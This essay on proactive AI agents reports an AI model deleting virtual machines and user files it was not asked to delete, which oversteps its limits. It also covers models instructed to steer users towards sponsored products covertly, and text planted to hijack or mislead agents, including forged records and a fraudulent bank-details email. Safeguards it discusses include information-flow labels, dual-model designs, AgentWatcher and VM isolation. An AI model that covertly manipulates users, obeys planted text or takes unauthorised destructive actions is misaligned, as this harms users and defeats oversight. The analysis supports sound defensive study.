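The company that makes the agent could do the same thing without planting any text, since it writes the agent's instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 people. Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. Some used a search engine, and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software randomly marked one in five books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

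| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

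A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias received a score of zero.

Moving from search to chat made no significant difference. Telling the model to persuade produced the large increase, which was similar for all five models. Labels and a warning reduced the rate by 5.7 points, but this could be due to chance.

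The models praised the sponsored books, but Salvi and colleagues found that the models' success was more closely linked to playing down rival books, either by adding caveats or by describing them in a few flat words. Personalisation had the next strongest link, which fits the results for Private Binding. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so these links don't prove that a particular tactic changed people's choices.

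This may explain why the labels had so little effect. A label identifies the sponsored book, but the reader may not realise that the lukewarm description of another book is also meant to sell the sponsored one. An agent that volunteers a single suggestion has even less need to criticise the alternatives, because it can leave them out.

People didn't seem to regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, 30 to 39 per cent of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, this share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive model and hardly changed in the search group. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had really convinced people. But the test may not be very sensitive, because most people in every group preferred the dollar.

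Participants had come to the chat to find a book, and they chose one inexpensive book in a single session. Someone buying a £900 extractor would probably compare more carefully. But a real advertiser would match products to people, whereas the labels in the study were random, so the persuasion could be stronger.

### How the maker's income can affect advice

A company's income can affect its agent's advice even if the company never tells the agent to deceive people. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which advertisers pay to influence a model's recommendations. The system chooses the answer with the highest combined advertiser value and user satisfaction. One possible use the paper mentions is a personal agent in a pair of glasses that recommends a restaurant as the wearer walks into a food court.

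Suppose the quieter extractor would give the joiner 8 points of satisfaction and its maker pays nothing, while the other would give her 6 points and is worth 3 to its advertiser. The system would recommend the second, even though it suits her less, because 6 + 3 is more than 8 + 0. It would still avoid a terrible machine, because her satisfaction counts towards the total.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) holds AI developers to the standard of a trustee or a lawyer, who must put the client's interests first. On this view, a developer that controls the assistant and also profits from something other than the user's benefit has a conflict of interest, which breaches its duty of loyalty even if no user is harmed. The paper is mainly about companies that profit from keeping people engaged, but the argument applies equally to companies that earn commissions. Correcting one bad recommendation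 would not remove the conflict, because the company would have the same incentive when making its next decision.

A critic could answer that this standard is too strict, since advertising pays for services that many people could not otherwise afford. The conflict may still make the agent less useful, because users may limit personalisation, and an agent that knows less about its user gives worse advice. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI companies that sell both subscriptions and advertising, cites a survey in which some users of AI assistants said they would be less willing to use personalisation if the assistant carried ads.

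### What the companies promise

Meta has the most direct financial interest in what its agent recommends. Muse launched without advertising, according to Axios, but Zuckerberg told investors in October that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that shopping is the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of over $200. Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its other apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more.

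A fee on sales differs from paid placement. If every seller paid the same rate, Meta would have little reason to favour one over another at the same price. But it would earn nothing if Muse told the joiner that a £15 filter from a local shop would fix her old extractor. With a proactive agent, the incentive also affects the wake decision, since each suggestion to buy something is a chance to earn a fee.

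Muse's instructions may already favour some sellers. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) describes an instruction file reported by State of Brand. According to the file, Muse checks at most three web stores for each request, and only products in Meta's own catalogue can be bought without leaving the chat. Preferring well-known shops may protect people from fraud, and limiting the search reduces computation. But Muse might never consider a better extractor from a small manufacturer, and the joiner would not know that it was missing.

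Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from its advertising systems, but the promise doesn't cover Meta AI, the assistant in its social apps. Meta (2025) announced that it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads, except on subjects such as health and religion. Zuckerberg had earlier spoken of opportunities to "insert paid recommendations" in Meta AI, according to Newswav's *Meta to use your AI chats to give you targeted ads*. The separation in Muse is therefore a policy that Meta could change.

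OpenAI shows ads in ChatGPT on its Free and Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it promises that ads do not influence answers and that the Plus and Pro plans, which include dots, will not have ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ad system is separate from the one that writes replies, although it uses a language model to interpret the conversation and nominate ads. The separation counts in OpenAI's favour because it makes the ads more like the neutral placement in the book experiment than the persuasive chat.

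OpenAI is still changing what its ad programme allows. At the launch, it had reserved the right to add new formats (Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). By August it had changed its ad rules four times since March and allowed some health and finance ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). In September it began testing ads that open a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). Someone who clicks on such an ad is talking to an assistant that works for the seller, which is close to the condition in which most people chose a sponsored book.

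Anthropic has made the broadest promise. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out ads, advertiser influence on answers and product placements that users did not ask for. Its example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An ad-funded assistant would have a reason to look for something to sell, when the cause might be stress. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. It says it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the policy.

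The post appeared months before Duet, and one of its principles, that the user and not an advertiser should initiate dealings with other companies, is hard to apply to a proactive agent. If Duet detects that the extractor is failing and suggests a replacement, neither the user nor an advertiser has initiated anything.

Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, argues that the agent's loyalty to its user is what matters. A maker's promise to refuse advertisers' money only partly protects that loyalty, because a provider can plant text in a product listing without paying the maker. In the tests with planted text, Claude Opus 4.6 steered more users to the provider's product even though no advertiser was involved.

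## When does a suggestion take the decision away from the user?

An agent can steer its user even when no seller is involved. Suppose the joiner is due to meet an architect, who may send her work, at ten on Thursday, and her timber supplier emails to say a delivery will arrive at the same time. She could move the meeting, ask the supplier for an afternoon slot, have her apprentice sign for the timber, or talk to the architect while the lorry unloads. Her agent chooses to move the meeting and tells her only, "Your meeting with the architect needs to move to Friday."

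Here, a person has autonomy over a decision if she can see that she has a choice, knows the main alternatives, and can refuse the suggestion with little effort or penalty. The agent's message presents the move as necessary and leaves out the other options. She can still refuse, but only if she realises she has a choice.

This definition doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. Moving the meeting may well be the best plan, but she would hardly have decided on it herself. A foolish suggestion doesn't harm her autonomy if she can easily recognise and dismiss it.

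### Choosing what the user notices

If the joiner's mail this week contains twelve matters that need a decision and her agent raises eight, she decides only those eight. She does nothing about the other four, although she never chose to ignore them. She cannot overrule the agent's choice to leave them out because she doesn't know about it.

In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes deliberately handing over this kind of judgement. Muse, dots and Duet each send him a morning summary of his inbox, and Muse also keeps a running checklist of the emails that need a reply. At first he checked the inbox as well, but after a few months he became comfortable leaving it to the agents. He still turns down every reply they draft because he wants to know what goes out in his name and what it commits him to.

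That is a sensible place to draw the line if the main danger is saying the wrong thing, because Siegler can see a bad draft. But he may not see an email that the agents wrongly classify as unimportant. While he was still checking, he could compare the agents' choices with his own. Now he may learn of a missed email only when the sender complains, so a long run without apparent problems is weaker evidence of the agents' reliability than it seems.

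An agent's records of accepted suggestions have a similar weakness. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of wearable assistants, warns designers not to treat every accepted suggestion as evidence of benefit, or every dismissal as a permanent preference. It recommends studying whether people can notice, correct and cancel mistaken help while continuing what they were doing. The experts in the Lumière experiment had no measure of whether people could do this.

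*Unprompted*, an essay from Agents and Agency, compares proactive agents to recommendation feeds, which already choose what billions of people see each day. The comparison is fair as far as attention goes, but the essay offers no measurements, and there seems to be no experiment that gives people an always-on agent and measures which decisions they stop noticing.

### Preparing one option in full

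When the agent suggested cancelling the joiner's design software, it drafted the cancellation letter but not a request for the old price. The draft works like a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing or that takes the least effort to choose.

In the best-known experiment on defaults, *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed. When they had to opt out, 82 per cent stayed donors. When there was no default and they had to choose, 79 per cent agreed. The default against donating therefore roughly halved consent, even though changing the answer took one click.

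*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation. The true average may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš et al., 2022) corrected for this in a broader collection of nudges, and the average effect fell almost to zero. That collection mixed defaults with many weaker techniques, such as reminders and labels, so the result doesn't refute the research on defaults.

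An agent's draft is a recommendation, and it also saves real work. Suppose that asking for the old price is worth £60 to the joiner on average, that cancelling is worth £50, and that writing either message would take £15 of her time:

| What the agent drafts | Value of asking | Value of cancelling | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 − 15 = 45 | 50 − 15 = 35 | Asks for the old price |
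| The cancellation only | 60 − 15 = 45 | 50 | Cancels |
| Both messages | 60 | 50 | Asks for the old price |

She acts reasonably in every row, and in the second she is £5 better off than with no draft. But the agent decided which option would be easier for her, which changed her choice. Drafting both messages would have left the decision with her and taken a few seconds of computing.

None of these default studies involved an AI agent. A draft could influence the user more than a pre-ticked box does because it saves more effort, or less because the user knows that software wrote it and that it may be wrong.

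### Checking an answer instead of finding one

Judging a finished recommendation is a different task from working out the answer oneself. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, from 82 to 46 per cent.

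These were specialists doing work they had trained for. The joiner knows far more about oak than about contract law, so on a disputed clause she is more like the inexperienced readers. Her agent could meet all three conditions for autonomy and still lead her to a decision she would have rejected if she had thought about it first.

Drafts can also affect what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. They were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a paragraph supporting that side, and their answers in a later survey also shifted towards it.

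That assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now very old, but later work found the same kind of shift. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people, using biased autocomplete suggestions on several political subjects. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position even when people were warned about the bias.

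Both assistants offered text while people were writing, without being asked each time, so they are closer to proactive agents than a chatbot is. The participants wrote about public questions on which many of them probably had no firm view. It is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that the joiner would come to think worse of her supplier after approving a few sharply worded drafts.

### One suggestion worded three ways

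Earlier, a thief used factual framing to make an agent act. The agent can also use it on its own user, without anyone having planned it, by presenting its judgement as a fact. Here are three messages it could send about Thursday's clash:

| Message | Can she see a choice? | Which alternatives does she learn of? | What does refusing take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've moved your meeting with the architect to Friday at two, because your timber arrives at ten on Thursday." | Only afterwards | None | Writing to the architect again, and looking disorganised |
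| "Your meeting with the architect needs to move, because your timber arrives at ten on Thursday. I've drafted a message suggesting Friday at two." | Barely | None | Working out that the meeting could stay, and finding another answer |
| "Your timber delivery and your meeting with the architect are both at ten on Thursday. I could ask the architect for Friday at two or ask the supplier for an afternoon slot, or you could keep both. Would you like me to do either?" | Yes | Three | One word |

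The second message contains a hidden judgement. The meeting and the delivery do clash, but "needs to move" assumes that the delivery matters more than the meeting or is harder to change. If the joiner has never told the agent this, it has made the most important decision for her and left her to choose only the day and time. "The meeting and the delivery clash" would be just as short and would leave that decision to her.

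The first message is more candid in one way, because she learns from it that the agent acted. That may be all she wants when the agent moves a dentist's check-up, which she reschedules twice a year anyway. But if it moves a meeting with an architect she hopes to impress, the change may already have made a bad impression by the time she reads the message.

The third message takes longer to read, and an agent that wrote this way about everything would soon be tiresome. The agent also still influences her decision, because it chose which alternatives to list and left out the apprentice. But she is more likely to think of him, because she now knows that the problem is a clash rather than a meeting that has to move.

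### How unrequested help feels

People don't necessarily welcome an AI's help more when it asks first. Harari and Amir (2025) tested this in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* with 571 full-time workers in the United States. Participants imagined preparing a client presentation in PowerPoint. In one version, they asked an AI add-on for help. In another, the add-on popped up, offered some ideas and asked, "Would you like me to proceed?" In a third, it attached a draft with the message, "I took the liberty of helping you with this."

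The researchers then measured self-threat, the feeling that something casts doubt on one's competence, with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". They also asked whether participants would accept the help and use the tool again:

| How the help came | Self-threat | Willingness to accept | Likelihood of future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker asked for it | 2.47 | 5.38 | 58.7 |
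| The AI offered and waited for an answer | 2.93 | 4.88 | 51.5 |
| The AI did the work unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 | 55.6 |

People found unrequested help modestly more threatening than requested help, by about 0.35 standard deviations when it was an offer and 0.29 when it was a finished draft. The difference between the two was not significant, so waiting for permission did not measurably reduce the threat.

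Asking first is still useful because it protects people's ability to turn down help, whereas Harari and Amir measured how people felt about the help. Their comparison was also uneven. In one version, workers were offered some ideas if they uploaded the data, while in the other they received a finished draft, which may have made up for some of the irritation.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 761 workers, compared help from ChatGPT with help from a human colleague. Unrequested help raised self-threat more than requested help did, by about 0.8 standard deviations when it came from the colleague and about 0.24 when it came from ChatGPT. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT partly because people found its help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had asked for it, so asking did not fully protect their sense of competence.

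The participants only read a short scene about a visible, professional task and reported what they thought they would do. A joiner whose agent tells her about a double booking has less reason than someone in that scene to feel that her skill is in doubt, though she might feel that way if the agent offered to redesign a staircase.

Studies in which people actually used an assistant report milder effects. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solving a problem got help either when they pressed a button or at timed intervals, and both groups reported similar control. One person in the timer group described the help as "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely". But that group could choose the interval and the number of steps the AI took. Under Tang and colleagues' test, a timer that the user sets isn't proactive, so the result is better evidence for adjustable help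 than for an agent that chooses when to help.

*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool closer to an agent of that kind. The tool monitors how a person writes a story, guesses what kind of difficulty they are having and prepares suggestions after 20 seconds without typing. A small notification shows that the suggestions are ready, and the writer can open or ignore them. The researchers expected people to feel less ownership of their stories, but saw no such decline across two studies with 21 engineers from one company.

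Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the writers found it easy to refuse suggestions because they had put no effort into requesting them. Someone who has spent five minutes composing a prompt may feel obliged to use the answer. This argument for proactive help concerns the third condition for autonomy, but they offer it as a hypothesis. The study had so few participants and such short sessions (20 to 25 minutes) that it could easily have missed a real decline.

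Reactions also differed between participants. One welcomed help with phrasing but felt that "my territory was invaded" by unrequested ideas for the story's theme. A red dot alone made others feel pressed for time. The tool could not tell whether someone who had stopped typing was stuck or thinking.

### Losing practice

A user whose agent catches every deadline has little reason to keep her own list. After a year, the joiner may no longer remember which contracts renew in winter or how to read a notice clause. She could still reject any particular suggestion, but doing without the agent would be much harder than it was at first. The third condition therefore weakens gradually as she loses practice, and no single message is the cause.

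Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine, where AI systems for colonoscopy mark possible polyps on the screen, unasked, as the doctor looks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised experiment, and a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

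*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked on a task with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without (a difference of 0.74 standard deviations). They were not significantly faster at the task. The assistant answered on request, so the result concerns AI help in general, not unprompted suggestions. An agent that volunteers answers could plausibly do more harm, because users may see the answer before they have tried the problem themselves.

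Colonoscopy and programming are skills that people need to keep, but much of what proactive agents take over, such as comparing broadband bills, involves skills that few people would mind losing. For the joiner, the skill worth protecting is probably her judgement of which customers and suppliers deserve her attention.

None of these experiments followed users of the agents released in the autumn, the oldest of which, Muse, is three months old. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* calls for long-term studies of how repeated interventions affect agency, learning and reliance in everyday life. Coco's week-long trial measured whether its help came at the right moments, but didn't test whether people could manage as well without it afterwards.

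### Agents that find their own work

An agent can also take a decision away by starting a job nobody wanted. On 27 August 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was developing a persistent mode for Codex, its coding agent. Code for the mode had appeared in OpenAI's public repository. According to Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent*, the agent would work until the user put it to sleep, and a feature called "Proactivity" would have it create follow-up tasks for itself. Gizmodo points out that this is useful only if the agent is good at predicting what should come next.

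The instructions are more restrained than the headlines were. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026), a blog analysis of the published template, describes a cycle of waking, checking and sleeping. When the agent has finished a task and has no other requests, it looks for useful follow-up work. It wakes every one to three minutes during active work, and less often when progress is slow. Before each sleep it records its goal, the current state, what would count as finished, and when to check again.

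The blog suggests judging any background agent by who decides when it wakes and what it does. With a scheduled task, the user decides both. Other coding tools let the agent work on its own until it reaches an endpoint the user has set. In persistent mode, the model would decide both when to wake and what to do.

The template limits the agent to what the user has authorised and states that "Persistence does not broaden that scope", so the agent must ask before it changes anything else. In the blog's hypothetical example, an agent repairs a faulty test, watches until the repair passes, and then notices two similar risks in the same file. It should report them and ask whether to fix them.

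That rule protects the user's files better than her attention. Even if the agent was fully authorised to investigate the two risks, she may not have wanted the work done. It may already have used part of her allowance, and she now has to answer a question about something she may have planned to delete.

A written rule also works only if the model applies it, and OpenAI had reason to doubt that it always would. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, the company warned in the model's system card, which describes its tests, that Sol tended to treat actions as allowed unless someone had clearly forbidden them. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on the model, recounts an example from the card in which a user asked Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them, so it deleted machines 5, 6 and 7, and afterwards acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be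 lost.

After the release, several users complained that Sol had deleted their files, including one who lost almost everything on a Mac. Jucan (2026) reports in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* that OpenAI confirmed that unauthorised deletions had occurred, but described them as rare mistakes made in good faith. Those users had given Sol a task, so the deletions are not evidence about volunteered suggestions or persistent mode. They suggest, however, that a model may misjudge the limits of its task, and an agent that sets its own tasks will reach those limits more often.

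When the blog appeared on 3 September, OpenAI still had the mode switched off on its servers and no customer had used it, so nobody outside the company could know how often it would start unwanted work. Dots, released later that month, also look for ways to help, but their tools are read-only.

ChatGPT Pulse had already shown a milder form of the problem. According to the blog, its morning cards sometimes returned to matters that users had settled weeks before, just to fill the page. An agent that must produce something every day will tend to bring up subjects the user has finished with.

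An agent can also create unwanted work for other people. OpenAI staff connected ChatGPT to Slack, their messaging service. According to the company's president, Greg Brockman, people disliked it when a colleague's ChatGPT asked them for help, even with tasks they would gladly have done if the colleague had asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the joiner's agent wrote to the architect by itself, it would use up some of the architect's goodwill towards the joiner, who might have preferred to save it for a larger favour.

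### The case for help nobody requested

An assistant that waits for questions can also limit a person's autonomy, because she must first know that she has a choice. The joiner had forgotten the clause that fixed her timber price. With a reactive assistant, she would probably have accepted the increase, even though nobody had pressured her or hidden anything. The agent's unrequested message made her aware that she had a choice.

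This case is fairly common because people often cannot think what to ask for, as Siegler argued in explaining the new agents' appeal. Shao and colleagues add that reactive agents, which wait to be asked, may mainly benefit people who already know when and how to use them. Such agents favour users with the training or confidence to ask good questions.

*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) argues that writing assistants should give suggestions only on request, because unrequested ones can leave writers feeling managed. It acknowledges that people may then miss useful suggestions or forget that help exists, and it accepts optional proactive help for routine text and for accessibility. Its evaluation included only requested suggestions, so it doesn't directly compare them with unrequested ones.

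Delegation can also be an exercise of autonomy. Managers have long let secretaries decide which letters reach them, and nobody thinks this makes the managers less free. Siegler chose to give up the inbox, tried several agents and kept the writing for himself. This defence is strong when a person knows what she has delegated and can easily take it back. It is weaker when she switched on a connector and finds months later that the agent now decides which customers she hears from first.

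Help can also leave skills intact if it makes people think. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey maths practice with or without GPT-4. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with an ordinary chat version did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A tutor version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice results by 127 per cent and largely avoided the drop in exam results, but did not improve them.

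Unlike a tutor that waits to be asked, a proactive agent can teach users while they are still working on a problem. The workshop report's examples are pointing out a missing constraint and stopping somebody from committing too early. In the joiner's case, the agent could write, "Your contract has a clause about price changes. Do you want to look at it before you answer the supplier?" and link to the page. Reading the clause would take her five minutes and approving a draft only one, so she may prefer the draft on a morning with three deliveries, but if she reads the clause she might remember it herself next time.

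## Which safeguards limit the harm, and what do they cost?

A company can limit what the agent reads, what it concludes from doubtful text, what it tells other people and what it does. No single safeguard covers every step from the joiner's inbox to a finished action. When the agent asks her to read a contract clause herself, it takes her five minutes. Other safeguards are a greater burden because they cost money, use more computing power or stop some suggestions from reaching her.

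### Reading less

An agent can't leak an email it never read. If the clinic writes to a second address that the joiner never connects to the agent, the agent can't infer that she is having an operation, store that fact or mention it to a customer. It also can't warn her that she has a staircase to fit a week after the operation. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes a dilemma between personalisation and privacy, because the context that helps an agent understand its user also lets it infer things the user never stated.

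Letting the agent read less can sharply reduce its useful suggestions, because a suggestion may depend on all of its sources, as the one about the design software did. Someone who disconnects a quarter of her data may lose far more than a quarter of the useful suggestions, and she won't know which ones she lost.

Narrow permissions let the agent read only part of a connected source. The joiner might let it read only her suppliers' emails, for example. This suits the way people decide what to share, but she has to set the rule before she knows who will email her. A broad permission elsewhere can also bypass a narrow one, as when Muse read Signal messages through its access to notifications.

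Permissions that expire are awkward for an agent that works at night, when the user may be asleep and unable to renew them. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the same difficulty with Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps to run cloud services. Human review made the agent safer but less independent, and letting it work alone with credentials that stayed valid raised the risk. Microsoft therefore moved control out of the model and into the software around it.

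### Processing on the user's own device

The agent can also read everything but keep the data on the user's own computer. Muse Glimmer, which Intel supports, is a downloadable model with 30 billion parameters that can run an always-on agent on a PC or a single consumer graphics card. Meta derived it from Muse Spark, the larger model behind Muse.

The joiner would have to buy a suitable computer, leave it on overnight and accept a smaller model. The smaller model could be a serious drawback, because GPT-4.1-mini did much worse than GPT-5 in the test by Pasternak and colleagues. As a compromise, Coco splits the work between a small local model and a larger one in the cloud. The company then receives less data, but probably the most revealing part.

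Local processing changes who holds the data, but not what the agent does with it. An agent running on the joiner's own computer could still treat the thief's email about the bank as genuine, or tell her customer about the operation.

### Sealed computers in the cloud

Muse's virtual machines keep each user's data separate and also protect users from their own agents. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta assumed the agent may be under attack. The agent therefore runs in a closed compartment, where it can use an account without seeing the password. An attacker who succeeded could misuse the joiner's email account for a while but could not steal her password.

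These barriers don't stop Meta itself from looking inside a user's machine. Its policies forbid this, but a Meta vice-president told Wired that the company technically could, SiliconANGLE reports.

Engineers found several flaws in Muse's isolation in the weeks before its launch, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). At least one could have let an ordinary user break out of the virtual machine and reach sensitive Meta databases. According to an internal post, the repair work began on 27 August and took a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse launched on 8 September, so some of the work probably continued afterwards. A source at Meta called the protections "half-baked", while a spokesperson said the company was proud of its work on safety. Meta pays up to $300,000 to anyone who reports a new way to escape the virtual machine.

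The Confidential VM, which Meta planned to release before the end of 2026, would also prevent the company from reading the data inside it. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that even the computer's owner cannot read. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026), a conference talk description, notes that this protects data only while the machine is using it. Stored data needs its own encryption, and someone has to manage the key. In the proposed design, a separate service releases the key only after verifying the machine's identity.

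Meta promised that only the user would hold the key. But Muse works while the user sleeps, so the sealed machine must somehow use the key then without exposing it to Meta.

The language model is another weak point. At launch, Muse sent limited data out of the virtual machine to run the model (inference) and to report technical information about the software (telemetry). If the model runs on ordinary servers, the joiner's email leaves the sealed machine whenever the model reads it, so Meta would need to seal those servers too. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes an earlier, similar attempt: an environment for processing messages that nobody, including Meta, can enter and that independent researchers can keep checking. Without such outside checks, users of a Confidential VM would again have to trust the company.

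Sealing a machine makes faults harder to investigate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine whose isolation also kept out customers' security software. If a Confidential VM worked as promised, Meta would have more trouble telling whether an alarming bank balance was real or invented.

### Labelling data by origin

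The thief's email about the supplier's bank contains no instructions to the agent, so detectors that look for such instructions will miss it. Software can instead track where each piece of data came from and limit the agent's actions accordingly, a method called information-flow control.

*SPA* (2026) distinguishes two labels. A confidentiality label records how sensitive the data is, and an integrity label records how far the system trusts its source. FIDES, one system of this kind, combines the labels of everything the model has seen and checks every tool call against the result. In the simplest version, with numbered levels, the combination takes the highest sensitivity, C, and the lowest trust, I:

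C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ)

I = min(I₁, …, Iₙ)

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 2, and the joiner's agent has read four things:

| What the model has read | Sensitivity | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Her instruction to pay invoices on time | 1 | 2 |
| The supplier's invoice | 1 | 1 |
| The thief's email | 1 | 0 |
| The clinic's email | 2 | 0 |
| **Everything together** | **2** | **0** |

If payments require a trust level of at least 1, the software refuses the one requested in the thief's email, even if the model tries to make it. If messages to customers must have a sensitivity of 1 or lower, the software also refuses the draft that mentions the operation.

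A rule that stops an agent from acting on the outside world once it has read both a stranger's message and private data also blocks almost all legitimate actions. A morning's mail usually contains both, so the agent could soon no longer pay an invoice or write to a customer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels become useless.

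Labels on individual values allow finer control. A payment tool could require the account number to come from the joiner's saved list of payees, while accepting the amount and date from an email. The thief might still trigger a payment, but it would go to the real supplier. If the supplier really had changed banks, the joiner would have to make one phone call to confirm the new number before the agent could use it.

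The software has to keep these labels outside the text that the model reads. When Choi and colleagues tried their forged records on six models, the forgeries worked 31.3 to 43.3 per cent of the time in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3 to 100 per cent of the time in web page data. They could still work after the software had altered their punctuation to make it harmless. Writing "untrusted" next to an email in the prompt is therefore a weak way to label it.

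### Separating the reader from the planner

Another design divides the work between two language models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this "dual-LLM pattern", which the software developer Simon Willison proposed. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, such as a date or a price, but cannot use tools.

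CaMeL refines this pattern by adding rules about where data may flow. For example, it allows an email to be sent only if the user supplied the recipients and all of them have the right to read its contents. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation by letting a helper model use tools, but restricts those tools once the model has read untrusted data.

These designs normally base the agent's plan on a user's request, but a proactive agent has no request to work from. A developer could write a standing plan instead, such as "look for deadlines and price changes, and report them". An email could then still influence which suggestions the joiner sees, and a lie in it might mislead her, but it couldn't make the agent do anything outside the plan.

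In principle, the separation could also weaken commercial steering. When comparing sawdust extractors, the quarantined model would return only each machine's price, weight and noise level, so the planted instruction to recommend one of them would never reach the model that chooses. A false noise level would still get through, as would a preference that the agent's maker had written into the plan.

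The main drawback of these safeguards is that they make agents less useful. Under the strictest defence that Choi and colleagues tested, the agent completed less than half as many ordinary tasks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) suggests that part of this kind of loss depends on how developers arrange a system of several agents. Some features of the arrangement had a rank correlation with the loss of up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, and denser systems lost less. A better arrangement might allow agents to complete more tasks under the same kind of defence.

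A less demanding safeguard, *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), traces an action back to the passages that influenced it most, and a second model checks those passages against written rules. On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, this cut the success rate of planted instructions from 22 per cent to 1 per cent or less, and the agent still completed 71 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 73. But the rules mainly cover planted instructions, so the system would be unlikely to flag the thief's email.

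But AgentWatcher could catch attacks that CaMeL misses. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an assistant to add a phishing advertisement to an email. The email still goes to the right recipient and the data flows as before, so the attack doesn't break CaMeL's rule. AgentWatcher could stop it with a written rule against planted promotions.

*The LLMbda Calculus* warns more generally that a guarantee based on data tracking holds only where the data is tracked. If the joiner's agent saves the false account number in its memory without a label, it may retrieve the number a week later with nothing to distinguish it from the agent's other stored information.

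### Checking a disclosure before it goes out

None of this helps the agent judge what a customer ought to know. Contextual integrity is the idea that information should flow according to the norms of its setting. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes how the company's researchers have tried to build it into agents, through a separate check on each message and through training.

PrivacyChecker lists each flow of information in a planned message, with its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms of sharing. It decides whether to allow or withhold each flow and gives a reason. The agent then writes the message without the withheld items. For the joiner's draft, it should allow the new date and withhold the operation. It works with existing models without retraining.

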